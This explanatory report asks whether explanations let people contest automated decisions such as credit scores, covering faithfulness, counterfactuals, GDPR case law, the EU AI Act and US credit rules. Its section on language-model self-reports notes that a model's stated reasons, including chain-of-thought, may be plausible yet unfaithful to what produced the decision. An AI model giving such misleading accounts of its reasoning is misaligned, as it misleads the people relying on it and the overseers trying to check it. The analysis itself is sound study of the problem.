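# Can explanations make high-stakes AI decisions contestable?

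## What does it mean to explain an automated decision, and to contest it?

An automated decision is a decision with legal or similarly serious effects on a person that software makes or largely determines. Banks use such software to grant or refuse credit, employers use it to filter job applicants, and public agencies use it to decide who qualifies for benefits. Some courts consult risk scores when sentencing. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, which is often not the company that built it. The affected person is the person the decision is about.

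Explaining an automated decision means saying why it was made, while contesting it means arguing that it was wrong and asking someone to undo it. An explanation can help a person contest a decision, but she may receive one and still have no chance to contest it. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes a loan applicant whose lender cites "insufficient credit history and high debt-to-income ratio". She knows the reason but has no way to check whether the lender read her data correctly, or to test whether a different figure would have changed the result.

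### From personal data to a decision

A lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay, but nobody can observe that in advance. So the lender uses features, which are measured facts associated with repayment, such as salary or the use of existing credit. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) sets out the next steps. A model, usually fitted to past cases by a machine-learning program, turns the features into an estimated probability that the applicant will repay. The lender approves applicants whose estimates are above a threshold. Choosing the threshold means choosing which mistakes to tolerate, since at any level the lender will turn away some people who would have repaid and lend to some who will not.

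An invented case shows the steps on a scale small enough to work by hand. Suppose a lender uses this formula:

Score = 40 + income in thousands − 8 × late payments − 0.5 × debt in thousands

The lender approves anyone who scores at least 60. One applicant has an income of 36,000, two late payments on file and debts of 20,000. Her score is 40 + 36 − 16 − 10 = 50, so the lender refuses her. The score stands in for the estimated probability, and 60 is the threshold. Many real models use far more features and combine them in ways that nobody could follow on paper.

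An automated decision can go wrong at every step. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations on government systems, lists the main types of error. The developers may have trained the model on inaccurate, biased or irrelevant data. The software may not reflect the law or policy it is meant to apply. The record about the individual may be wrong or incomplete, or an official may misread an unclear recommendation. A probabilistic tool will also get some cases wrong even when everyone has done their job perfectly. Freiesleben and colleagues mention that the public records a lender collects may belong to another person with the same name. The applicant seldom finds out, because she knows only about the data she entered herself.

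A human may be involved at several points along this path. In a fully automated process, the score determines the decision and nobody looks at the file. In other cases, the software makes a recommendation and an official decides, or an employee looks at the file only after a complaint. Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that giving a human the final say complicates a challenge, because the affected person then has to find out both how the model arrived at its recommendation and what the official did with it. An official can misuse a sound recommendation or compensate for a poor one.

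### Three sources of explanation

An interpretable model serves as its own explanation because it is simple enough for a person to read and check its actual computation. The loan formula is one example. The applicant can see that she lost 16 points for the late payments and 10 for the debt, and anyone who doubts the result can redo the sum. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for building such models rather than explaining opaque ones afterwards. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, are more cautious and treat a model's interpretability as a claim that somebody has to verify. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language-processing networks that gives each word a weight. Some researchers had treated the weights as a readable record of which words influenced the model's output, but later work cast doubt on this.

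When a model is too complex to read, the deployer can attach an explanation module, a separate component that produces explanations after the model has given its output. These are called post-hoc explanations. One common form, feature attribution, assigns each input a share of the responsibility for the result. Another, the counterfactual explanation, states which change in the inputs would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant whom a lender refuses on an income of £30,000 but would have accepted on £45,000. A module can find such a statement by searching over altered inputs, so nobody has to examine the model's inner workings or explain them to a layperson. Wachter and colleagues also expected this approach to suit deployers, who would have to reveal little about their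 algorithms.

Language models add another source of explanations, the self-report, in which the model states in words why it decided as it did. A deployer can give a language model an application file and ask for a decision with reasons. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes the forms these reasons can take. The model may write out its reasoning before its answer (a chain of thought), pick out the input words that mattered most, or state what change would have led to a different answer. The last two look just like the output of an explanation module, but a module arrives at its statement by analysing or probing the decision model. A language model generates its self-report the way it generates any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the stated reasons produced the decision.

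### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imagined language model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy from medical records. The model attributes its prediction to the patient's white blood cell count and serotonin level. A physician finds this medically sensible and accepts the prediction without further checks, but the prediction actually depends on how many days have passed since the patient's last visit. The model's explanation is plausible but unfaithful. The physician would be better off with a faithful one, because no physician would find the time since the last visit a convincing reason to expect epilepsy.

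Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. They argue that if the judge believes the explanation shows the model's real reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model by reading it carefully, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge that would not need the explanation. Their judgments measure plausibility instead. An explanation can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text whenever the model is right, and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, but they would learn nothing about how the model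 works.

Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation is an approximation that leaves something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to ask when a method is faithful enough for a given use. How to measure faithfulness remains unsettled. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers cannot observe a model's decision-making directly, so they rely on indirect tests. These tests make different assumptions, and their results can vary by task or model.

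A faithful explanation can still be false about the person. Suppose both late payments in the loan case belong to someone else with the applicant's name. "Two late payments lowered your score by 16 points" is still faithful, because the formula did subtract those points, but it sounds absurd to an applicant who has always paid on time. Her disbelief is useful because she would know to check the payment records. If the letter instead gave the size of the loan as the reason, which the formula ignores, she would find it easier to believe and would probably not contest the decision.

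### Justification, recourse and contestation

Wachter and colleagues named three purposes for an explanation: to understand a decision, to contest it, and to learn what to change to get a better result next time. They thought counterfactual explanations could serve all three. Huang and Grote doubt it, and the loan case suggests why.

A justification consists of reasons showing that the applicable rules permit or require the decision, whatever process produced it. The lender might point to its policy of refusing scores below 60 and to a law that allows it to count late payments. An employee could write this justification afterwards without knowing how the software reached its result. Huang and Grote use the word more broadly, to ask whether it is defensible to use the model at all on the population it scores. That question is largely for experts, who test and audit the system as a whole, whereas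 a refused applicant needs reasons that bear on her own case.

In much of the technical work, recourse means changing one's own circumstances so that a future decision comes out differently, while accepting the past one as correct. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, define it more broadly as the systematic process of reversing unfavourable decisions, which can include appeals.

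A person who contests a decision maintains that it was wrong when the deployer made it. The decision is contestable if she can challenge it on evidence and have it overturned when it is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues, who also define formal levels of contestability, distinguish contestation from recourse, in which the decision changes because the applicant's circumstances change. Contestation instead requires the decision to be corrected to fit her existing circumstances.

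| Situation | Income (thousands) | Late payments | Debt (thousands) | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The record as the lender holds it | 36 | 2 | 20 | 50 | Refusal |
| Recourse: she earns more | 46 | 2 | 20 | 60 | Approval |
| Recourse: she clears her debt | 36 | 2 | 0 | 60 | Approval |
| Contestation: one late payment is not hers | 36 | 1 | 20 | 58 | Refusal |
| Contestation: neither late payment is hers | 36 | 0 | 20 | 66 | Approval |

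Recourse requires the applicant to bring in another 10,000 a year or pay off everything she owes. If she can prove that both late payments belong to someone else, she doesn't have to do either, because her true score was 66 and the lender's own rule called for approval from the start. If she can prove this about only one of them, her record and score were still wrong, but her corrected score is 58 and the refusal stands.

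Now suppose the lender uses an explanation module to tell her that she would have been approved with an income of 46,000. This statement is faithful, but it doesn't help her challenge the decision, because it leaves out the late payments and may lead her to think she deserved the refusal. "With no late payments, the lender would have approved you" is just as faithful and would have alerted her to them at once. Huang and Grote observe that many counterfactual statements are true of the same decision, and that a deployer may have an incentive to mask its errors. Unlike recourse, which is cooperative, contestation sets the two sides against each other.

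The two aims also call for different features. Telling a job applicant that she would have got an interview if she had been three years younger gives her nothing to act on, though it may give her good grounds for a complaint. For plain errors in the data, Huang and Grote prefer to show people the record and ask them whether it is right, which is simpler than any counterfactual.

### What a challenge needs

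Courts had worked out much of this long before machine learning. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about welfare payments, required the state to give recipients timely notice with detailed reasons before it cut them off. The state also had to give them an effective chance to confront adverse witnesses and to present their own arguments and evidence to the decision maker. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 submissions on Australia's proposed AI ethics framework and found that most of them envisaged much the same processes for decisions by software as for decisions by people.

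To contest a decision, a person first needs notice that it was made, that software played a part in it, and that she can challenge it. Landau and colleagues want the notice to be detailed enough for her to see what she would have to present. She then needs grounds for thinking the decision was wrong, for example that the late payments are not hers or that a rule forbids the lender to use one of the features. An explanation is most likely to help her find these grounds, and several laws entitle her to one in some form.

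To show that the late payments are not hers, the applicant also needs to see the entries and have evidence to dispute them. Wachter and colleagues noted that a person may have to check tens of thousands of items if a deployer holds a lot of data and does not indicate which records mattered. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that should trigger a review from evidence that should overturn the decision. A clean set of bank statements might be enough to trigger a review, whereas proof that the account with the late payments belongs to a namesake ought to overturn the decision. The lender also has to be able to rerun the decision. Landau and colleagues call for careful records of each version of a system, because the same inputs must give the same output at the time of the challenge. If the lender has replaced its formula and kept no copy, nobody can establish that the corrected record would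 have scored 66.

The challenge also has to reach a reviewer with the power to reverse the decision. In the submissions that Lyons and colleagues studied, some submitters favoured review inside the organisation that made the decision, which is usually best placed to correct it. Others wanted an independent body such as an ombudsman or a court, though they recognised that going to court is slow and expensive. Stewart lists ways a challenge can fail even when the evidence is available. There may be nowhere to take it, there may be no standard for deciding an appeal, or the person may win but get no remedy, as when a credit bureau admits a mistake and leaves the record unchanged.

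Finally, the timing of a challenge matters. The loan applicant needs enough time to collect her documents before the deadline, and the reviewer has to answer while the answer can still help her. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, asks for published timelines alongside impartial review and real remedies. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the court required a hearing before the payments stopped. If the applicant wanted the loan to buy a house, an approval that arrives after the seller has found another buyer does little more than correct her file.

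## What must an affected person be told under current law?

When software rejects someone's application, what they must be told depends on where they live, what they applied for and how much of the decision a human made. The broadest entitlement is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 25 May 2018. Narrower European rules on consumer credit and AI systems began to apply in 2026. In the United States, lenders have had to give rejected applicants a statement of reasons since the 1970s, and Colorado and California will require some form of notice for other kinds of decision from January 2027.

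### The GDPR and the dispute of 2017

The GDPR places its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process someone's personal data. The controller may be the deployer or another company that supplies the deployer with a score.

Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide its own safeguards.

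Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require the controller to tell people in advance that it makes automated decisions, and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Article 15(1)(h) lets a person request the same information, including after a refusal. The controller normally has a month to answer.

In the GDPR, the word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, part of the introductory text. Recitals help courts interpret a regulation but create no duties by themselves, so scholars disagreed about whether anyone had a right to an explanation. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman started the debate with *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, circulated in 2016 and published in 2017. They expected the regulation to let people ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them.

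Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed. Article 22 lists the safeguards a controller must provide, and explanation is not among them, although earlier drafts had included it. Articles 13 and 14 apply before a decision is made, so they can only concern how a system works in general. Article 15 uses the same words, so Wachter and her colleagues read it the same way. On this reading, the loan applicant from the previous section could learn that the lender scores income, late payments and debt, but not why she scored 50.

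Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed, also in 2017. They argued that information is "meaningful" only if it means something to the person who receives it, and that it must let her use her other rights, such as the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that one could separate the system from the decision so neatly, since anyone with the loan formula and the applicant's record can work out her score.

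For some years, courts tended to take the narrower view of what controllers must disclose. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) cites rulings from Amsterdam and Austria that required controllers to disclose only the general weights of the factors, not the reasons for one person's result. Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), both about credit scores, have since changed this.

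### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman called OQ in the court papers after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA sent her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

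After the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court saw a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score. The lender might have to explain it, but generally could not, because SCHUFA had never told the lender how the score was produced.

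In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU treated the credit score itself as an automated decision. The court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refused loans to consumers whose scores were too low. When a lender "draws strongly" on a score, the agency that calculates it comes under Article 22 of the GDPR and owes the affected person information about the logic behind the score. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the CJEU's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

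The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. A credit agency whose clients rely heavily on its scores therefore needs one of the three exceptions to produce them. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the German law on scoring provided an exception, because that law regulated how companies use a score and not how an agency creates it.

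The judges treated reliance on the score in "almost all cases" as enough for Article 22 to apply, but they set no minimum. A lender whose staff regularly depart from the score could argue that the article does not apply, and an applicant has little way of knowing how often they do.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the explanation must contain

In the second case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract for 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her insufficiently creditworthy in an automated assessment. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved, and the agency appealed, citing trade secrecy.

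In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled for CK. The agency had told her little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The ruling became final, but the agency sent her nothing further. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, declined to act because it thought the agency had already done enough, so CK had to sue the city.

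The Vienna court that heard this claim noticed that the score the agency had sent CK showed very good credit standing, whereas the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to afford 10 euros a month. The court appointed an expert to say what a proper answer would contain. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

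The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled much of the 2017 dispute. The court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives the affected person "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. Like Selbst and Powles, it reasoned from the purpose of the information. A person who does not understand the reasons for a decision cannot properly use her right to contest it. The judges used Recital 71 to interpret the article, so it mattered less that the recital is not itself binding.

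The controller has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The explanation must therefore be faithful in the sense used in the previous section, and a plausible account of some other calculation does not comply. The agency had to explain how it reached the assessment that led to the refusal, and why that result differed from the one it had sent CK. If it had never given her the real credit profile, she could also demand a copy under her general right of access to her data.

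The judges did not adopt the expert's list. They held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies Article 15(1)(h), because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The explanation must let the person understand which of her data went into the decision and, according to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how the controller used them. The complexity of a model does not excuse the controller from explaining it.

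The CJEU suggested that it might be enough, for example, to tell the person how far a change in her data would have altered the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, though the judges did not use the term, and they left the Vienna court to decide whether it would be enough in CK's case. They did not say which changes a controller should choose, so a lender could still mention only a higher income. The loan applicant would then have to find the wrongly recorded late payments through her separate right to see the data.

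The agency's trade secrets gave it no general right to refuse an explanation. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the affected person may see. EU law therefore overrode an Austrian provision that normally denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret. Review by the regulator or court also lets someone other than the controller examine the actual calculation, which matters when the first explanation does not fit the outcome, as in CK's case. But the affected person may have to bring a complaint or lawsuit to get that review. After winning in 2019, CK waited more than five years for the CJEU's ruling, which the Vienna court still had to apply.

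The Irish law firm Arthur Cox (2025) advises companies to prepare simple explanations in advance, partly in the hope that they will never have to show a regulator or court the technical details. A clear explanation of this kind may be what an applicant needs, but it also gives her less reason to ask for an outside check, even when the explanation is wrong.

The legislature may change the articles that the CJEU interpreted. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The Commission also proposed letting controllers refuse access requests made for purposes other than protecting the requester's data, which could affect someone gathering evidence for a dispute. The Council of the EU's *Digital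 rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed their position on the wider package. As White explained in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, negotiations with the other EU institutions come next. The existing articles and both judgments remain in force in the meantime.

### New European rights for borrowers and for people assessed by AI

Borrowers have a more specific right under Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026. If a lender's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation covering the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her point of view and request a review of the assessment and the decision. The lender must tell refused applicants about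 these options.

Górski points out that the directive sets a much lower bar than the GDPR, since automated processing need only be "involved". Applicants don't have to show that the software decided alone, or that the lender drew strongly on a score. They also deal directly with the lender, even if the score came from an agency. The lender's duty to explain the "logic" is still vague. Górski thinks it could mean anything from a notice that the lender used AI to a full set of formulas, and expects courts to look to the similar wording of the GDPR for guidance. If they do, the Dun & Bradstreet ruling will also matter under the directive.

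The directive covers consumer loans of up to 100,000 euros and excludes mortgages. It probably would not cover CK's phone contract either, because paying monthly for a continuing service does not count as credit. Directives work through national legislation, so a borrower whose country has not yet passed the necessary law generally cannot enforce the directive itself against a private bank.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, lets a person ask the deployer of a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the system played in a decision and of the main elements of that decision. The deployer must have based the decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III of the act. The list includes systems for recruitment, education, public benefits and the administration of justice, and Article 86 excludes only those for critical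 infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it can help a job applicant whom a recruiter rejected after reading a software ranking. She would learn something about both the recruiter's decision and the software's role in it. But the article does not entitle her to any review, so she has to look to other law for a way to challenge the decision.

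Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides a right to an explanation. Górski concludes that it does not cover credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive applies instead. After the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, the same reasoning would seem to exclude most decisions that software makes alone, since the GDPR now gives people a right to an explanation of them. That leaves Article 86 most useful where a human makes the final decision with the help of a high-risk system.

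It is uncertain whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the act's timetable shortly before most of the act took effect. Under the amended text, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces, the act generally applies from 2 August 2026, and only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III are postponed. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it is not postponed. But the postponed sections contain the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, those sections start to apply to Annex III systems on 2 December 2027.

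A deployer could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk before that date, so Article 86 applies to nothing until then. An affected person could answer that Annex III already lists the systems, and that the legislature chose not to delay Article 86. The text supports either reading. She may also have trouble finding someone to complain to, because several countries had not yet appointed the authorities that supervise the act when the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed the matter in the summer of 2026.

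### The United States

American lenders work under an older and more concrete rule. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses an application to send an adverse action notice, generally within 30 days of receiving the completed application. The notice must state the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant that she can request them. This applies whether a person or a program made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, "you failed to reach a qualifying score" is not an acceptable reason.

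The official commentary on Regulation B requires a lender to give the actual reasons for a denial, even when the applicant will not see how they relate to repaying a loan. If a scoring system marked her down for the age of her car, the notice has to mention it. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. The notice can list "length of residence" without stating that hers was too short.

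The commentary also describes two acceptable ways of picking the principal reasons from a score: comparing the applicant, factor by factor, with people who only just passed, or comparing her with all applicants. The choice can change which reason comes first. Suppose that, in the invented loan case, people who only just passed have an average income of 38,000, one late payment and debts of 20,000. The applicant is 2 points behind them on income and 8 points behind on late payments, so late payments come first. If all applicants average an income of 52,000, 1.5 late payments and the same debts, she is 16 points behind them on income and 4 points behind on late payments, so income comes first.

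Both notices would be truthful. With so few factors, the lender would probably list income and late payments either way. But in a model with hundreds of factors, the entry she could prove wrong might be left off the list.

If the refusal is based on a credit bureau's report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the bureau. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute its contents, and the bureau generally has 30 days to investigate. This may be more useful than the list of reasons to someone whose file includes a namesake's late payments.

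The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, issued two circulars on complex models. The first, in May 2022, stated that a lender may not use an algorithm so opaque that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. The second, in September 2023, warned lenders against simply ticking the nearest reason on the bureau's sample form. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of her spending habits would probably have to say more than "purchasing history". The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Lenders and applicants can therefore no longer rely on its published view that a model's complexity is no excuse, but the act and Regulation B remain in force and still require lenders to give the actual reasons.

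No federal law requires a comparable statement of reasons for everyone whom software rejects for a job or a flat. Colorado will require explanations in more of these cases from 1 January 2027, under a law that the governor signed in May 2026 to replace one from 2024. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the law applies to software that materially influences decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. Deployers must tell people when they are interacting with such a system and, within 30 days of an adverse outcome, give the affected person a plain-language description of the software's role.

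She can also request the personal data that the system used, have factual errors corrected, and ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration". These rights closely follow the steps of a challenge. The duty to explain is less definite, because a company could describe the software's role without giving the reasons for the result. Much depends on the rules about the content of these notices, which the state attorney general must adopt by the day the duties begin. The attorney general also enforces the law and, until 2030, must first give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can still be cured. The law creates no new right for individuals to sue.

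The California privacy regulator's rules on automated decisions also start to bind deployers on 1 January 2027, and they cover finance, housing, education, employment and health care. They apply only where software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so a deployer can avoid them by involving a person who understands the output, considers other information and has the authority to change the result. A deployer covered by the rules must notify people before it uses the software and, in many cases, let them opt out. It does not have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

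Californians can also ask afterwards how the software processed their information and how the business used the output. Businesses may leave trade secrets out of the answer, and they don't have to submit them to a regulator or court, as the CJEU requires in the EU. The state's privacy law exempts much lending data because a federal financial privacy law covers it.

### The United Kingdom and Australia

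The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened Article 22. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed most significant automated decisions even when none of the three exceptions applies, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. The deployer must still inform the person about the decision, let her make representations, provide human intervention on request and let her contest the outcome. These safeguards apply when there is no "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. British courts may take the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings into account but do not have to follow them.

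Australia requires much less. From 10 December 2026, organisations under its Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their software uses for decisions that could significantly affect people, and what kinds of decisions these are. These policies disclose that automated decisions exist, but give a refused applicant no information about her own case. A 1977 law does entitle many people who challenge federal agencies to written findings and reasons.

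### The rules side by side

| Rule and starting date | Trigger | Content of the explanation | Right to human review | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 (May 2018) | Significant decision by software alone, including a score on which others draw strongly | Procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, in intelligible form | Yes | Data protection authorities, courts, compensation |
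| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) (November 2026) | Credit assessment that involves automated processing | Logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | Yes, by the lender | National authorities and courts, under national law |
| AI Act, Article 86 (August 2026, practical effect uncertain) | Significant decision based on a listed high-risk system, unless other EU law gives the right | Role of the system and main elements of the decision | No | National supervisory authorities |
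| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (1970s) | Refusal of credit or other adverse action, by any method | Specific principal reasons | No | Federal regulators and private lawsuits |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (January 2027) | Adverse outcome that software materially influenced | Plain-language description of the software's role, with details left to rulemaking | Yes | Attorney general |
| California rules (January 2027) | Significant decision in which software replaces or substantially replaces human judgment | How the software processed the person's information and how the business used the output | Only where the business offers an appeal in place of an opt-out | Privacy regulator and attorney general |
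| UK GDPR as amended (February 2026) | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision and the logic involved | Yes | Data protection regulator and courts |
| Australian Privacy Act (December 2026) | Use of personal information in software that makes or substantially assists significant decisions | General statement in the privacy policy | No | Privacy regulator |

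## Will regulators require an explanation component in deployed systems?

Under the laws in the previous section, deployers owe affected people reasons or information, but they can choose how to produce them. Regulators could go a step further and require every high-impact system to include an explanation module. There is a simple argument that they will:

1. The law requires reasons for many high-impact decisions.
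2. Opaque models do not supply reasons.
3. Regulators will therefore require a component that does.

### Who has made the argument

The idea of a separate explanation component goes back at least to *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), a report by lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists convened at Harvard. They wanted regulators to treat the explanation system as distinct from the AI system. The explanation system takes the same data as the AI system and produces a simple rule that people can read. The rule is faithful to the AI system if both give the same result for a particular person and still agree when her data changes slightly.

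In the loan case, a module might produce the rule "at this income and debt, the lender approves only applicants with no late payments". A tester can change the two late payments to one and then to none, and check whether the model refuses the first application, at 58 points, and approves the second, at 66, as the rule predicts. A regulator could therefore measure how often a module's rules match the model's decisions. Doshi-Velez and colleagues thought this would let regulators require explanations in certain contexts, or in a certain share of cases, and let the model use more complex logic in the rest. They also thought some companies might specialise in explanation systems.

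Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that opacity is "literally a legal blocker" to some uses of AI. He gave the example of mortgage assessments, which the law requires lenders to explain. He hoped that research into the inner workings of models would remove this obstacle, and that Anthropic could sell the results to industries that need explanations.

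Neither Doshi-Velez and colleagues nor Amodei predicts that regulators will make explanation modules compulsory. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommended that, for the time being, AI systems should have to provide explanations where a human decision maker would have to. Amodei opposed making companies examine the insides of their models at this stage, since it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He was thinking of safety checks on the most capable models, but a law on explanation modules would face a similar difficulty if nobody could specify what a good module does.

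### Reasons without a required component

The first premise is true of credit but much less true elsewhere. Even when humans make the decisions, the law requires explanations for only some of them. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that an American judge must explain a criminal sentence, but nobody can compel a jury to explain how it weighed a witness's testimony.

The second premise is true of the model alone, but a deployer can often get reasons from an opaque model by probing it. To find out whether race affected a loan decision, for example, a tester can change only the applicant's race and run the model again. The deployer could also use an interpretable model, or have an employee make the decision and write down why. A duty to give reasons is therefore compatible with several designs. American lenders have had to give reasons since the 1970s, and federal credit law still does not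 require them to have an explanation module. The "legal blocker" that Amodei described can just as easily lead a lender to keep its simpler model as to add such a module.

A practical difference between people and software also supports the prediction. A doctor can usually give her reasons months later if a patient sues, but software that has deleted its inputs cannot. Doshi-Velez and colleagues concluded that developers must plan for explanations when they design a system. They must decide what to store and which human terms, such as "age" or "income", the explanation will use. Rules about design therefore fit naturally with rules about giving reasons, but a design rule need not require an explanation component.

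| Duty | Who owes it to whom | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Give reasons for a decision | The deployer, to the affected person | EU data protection and credit law, US credit law, Canadian federal policy |
| Make the system's output interpretable | The provider, to the deployer | EU AI Act, from December 2027 for most high-impact decisions about people |
| Install a named explanation module | The provider or deployer, to the regulator | None of these laws, though insurance supervisors have suggested it as an option |

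### The AI Act's design rules

Articles 12 to 14 of the AI Act set requirements that providers must meet before putting a high-risk system on the market. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The listed purposes of these logs are to identify risks and monitor the system in use, not to help an affected person reconstruct the decision made about her. A log could show when the system ran and what it returned without showing why. Providers and deployers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months, but a dispute can last much longer. CK, the Austrian phone customer, was still in court more than five years after she first won.

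Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Providers must also supply instructions that cover topics including accuracy, limitations, human oversight and logging, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 13* page. The instructions must describe the system's technical means of explaining its output "where applicable". A provider whose system has an explanation module must therefore document it, but the article does not require other providers to add one.

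Article 14 of the act, on human oversight, comes closest to requiring an explanation component. According to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight*, the provider must design the system, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available. The provider of a simple scoring formula could probably comply with a clear manual. Without some kind of explanation component, though, the provider of an opaque hiring model might find it hard to show that a recruiter can interpret its rankings.

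These articles mainly serve the deployer's staff. A recruiter's screen could show which parts of a CV raised or lowered a score without the rejected applicant seeing any of it. Her right to an explanation comes from Article 86, which binds the deployer.

Much depends on technical standards, because the three articles state aims and leave the details open. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the EU formally recognises them. If a provider follows one, its system is presumed to comply with the law. A draft standard, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. If a standard treated explanation tools as the normal way to make output interpretable, many providers would install them. The law still wouldn't require them to, because they could prove compliance in other ways.

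### The postponement of 2026

The missing standards were a main reason the EU delayed the rules. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that companies still lacked standards and official guidance, and that several countries had been slow to appoint authorities. The Commission proposed to start the rules once the standards and other compliance tools were ready, or by a final deadline if they were not. Some industry groups wanted a full year after the standards appeared, while consumer and civil liberties groups opposed the delay. The Commission estimated that changing the timetable would save businesses between 68 and 204 million euros.

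The legislature chose fixed dates. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems that form part of regulated products.

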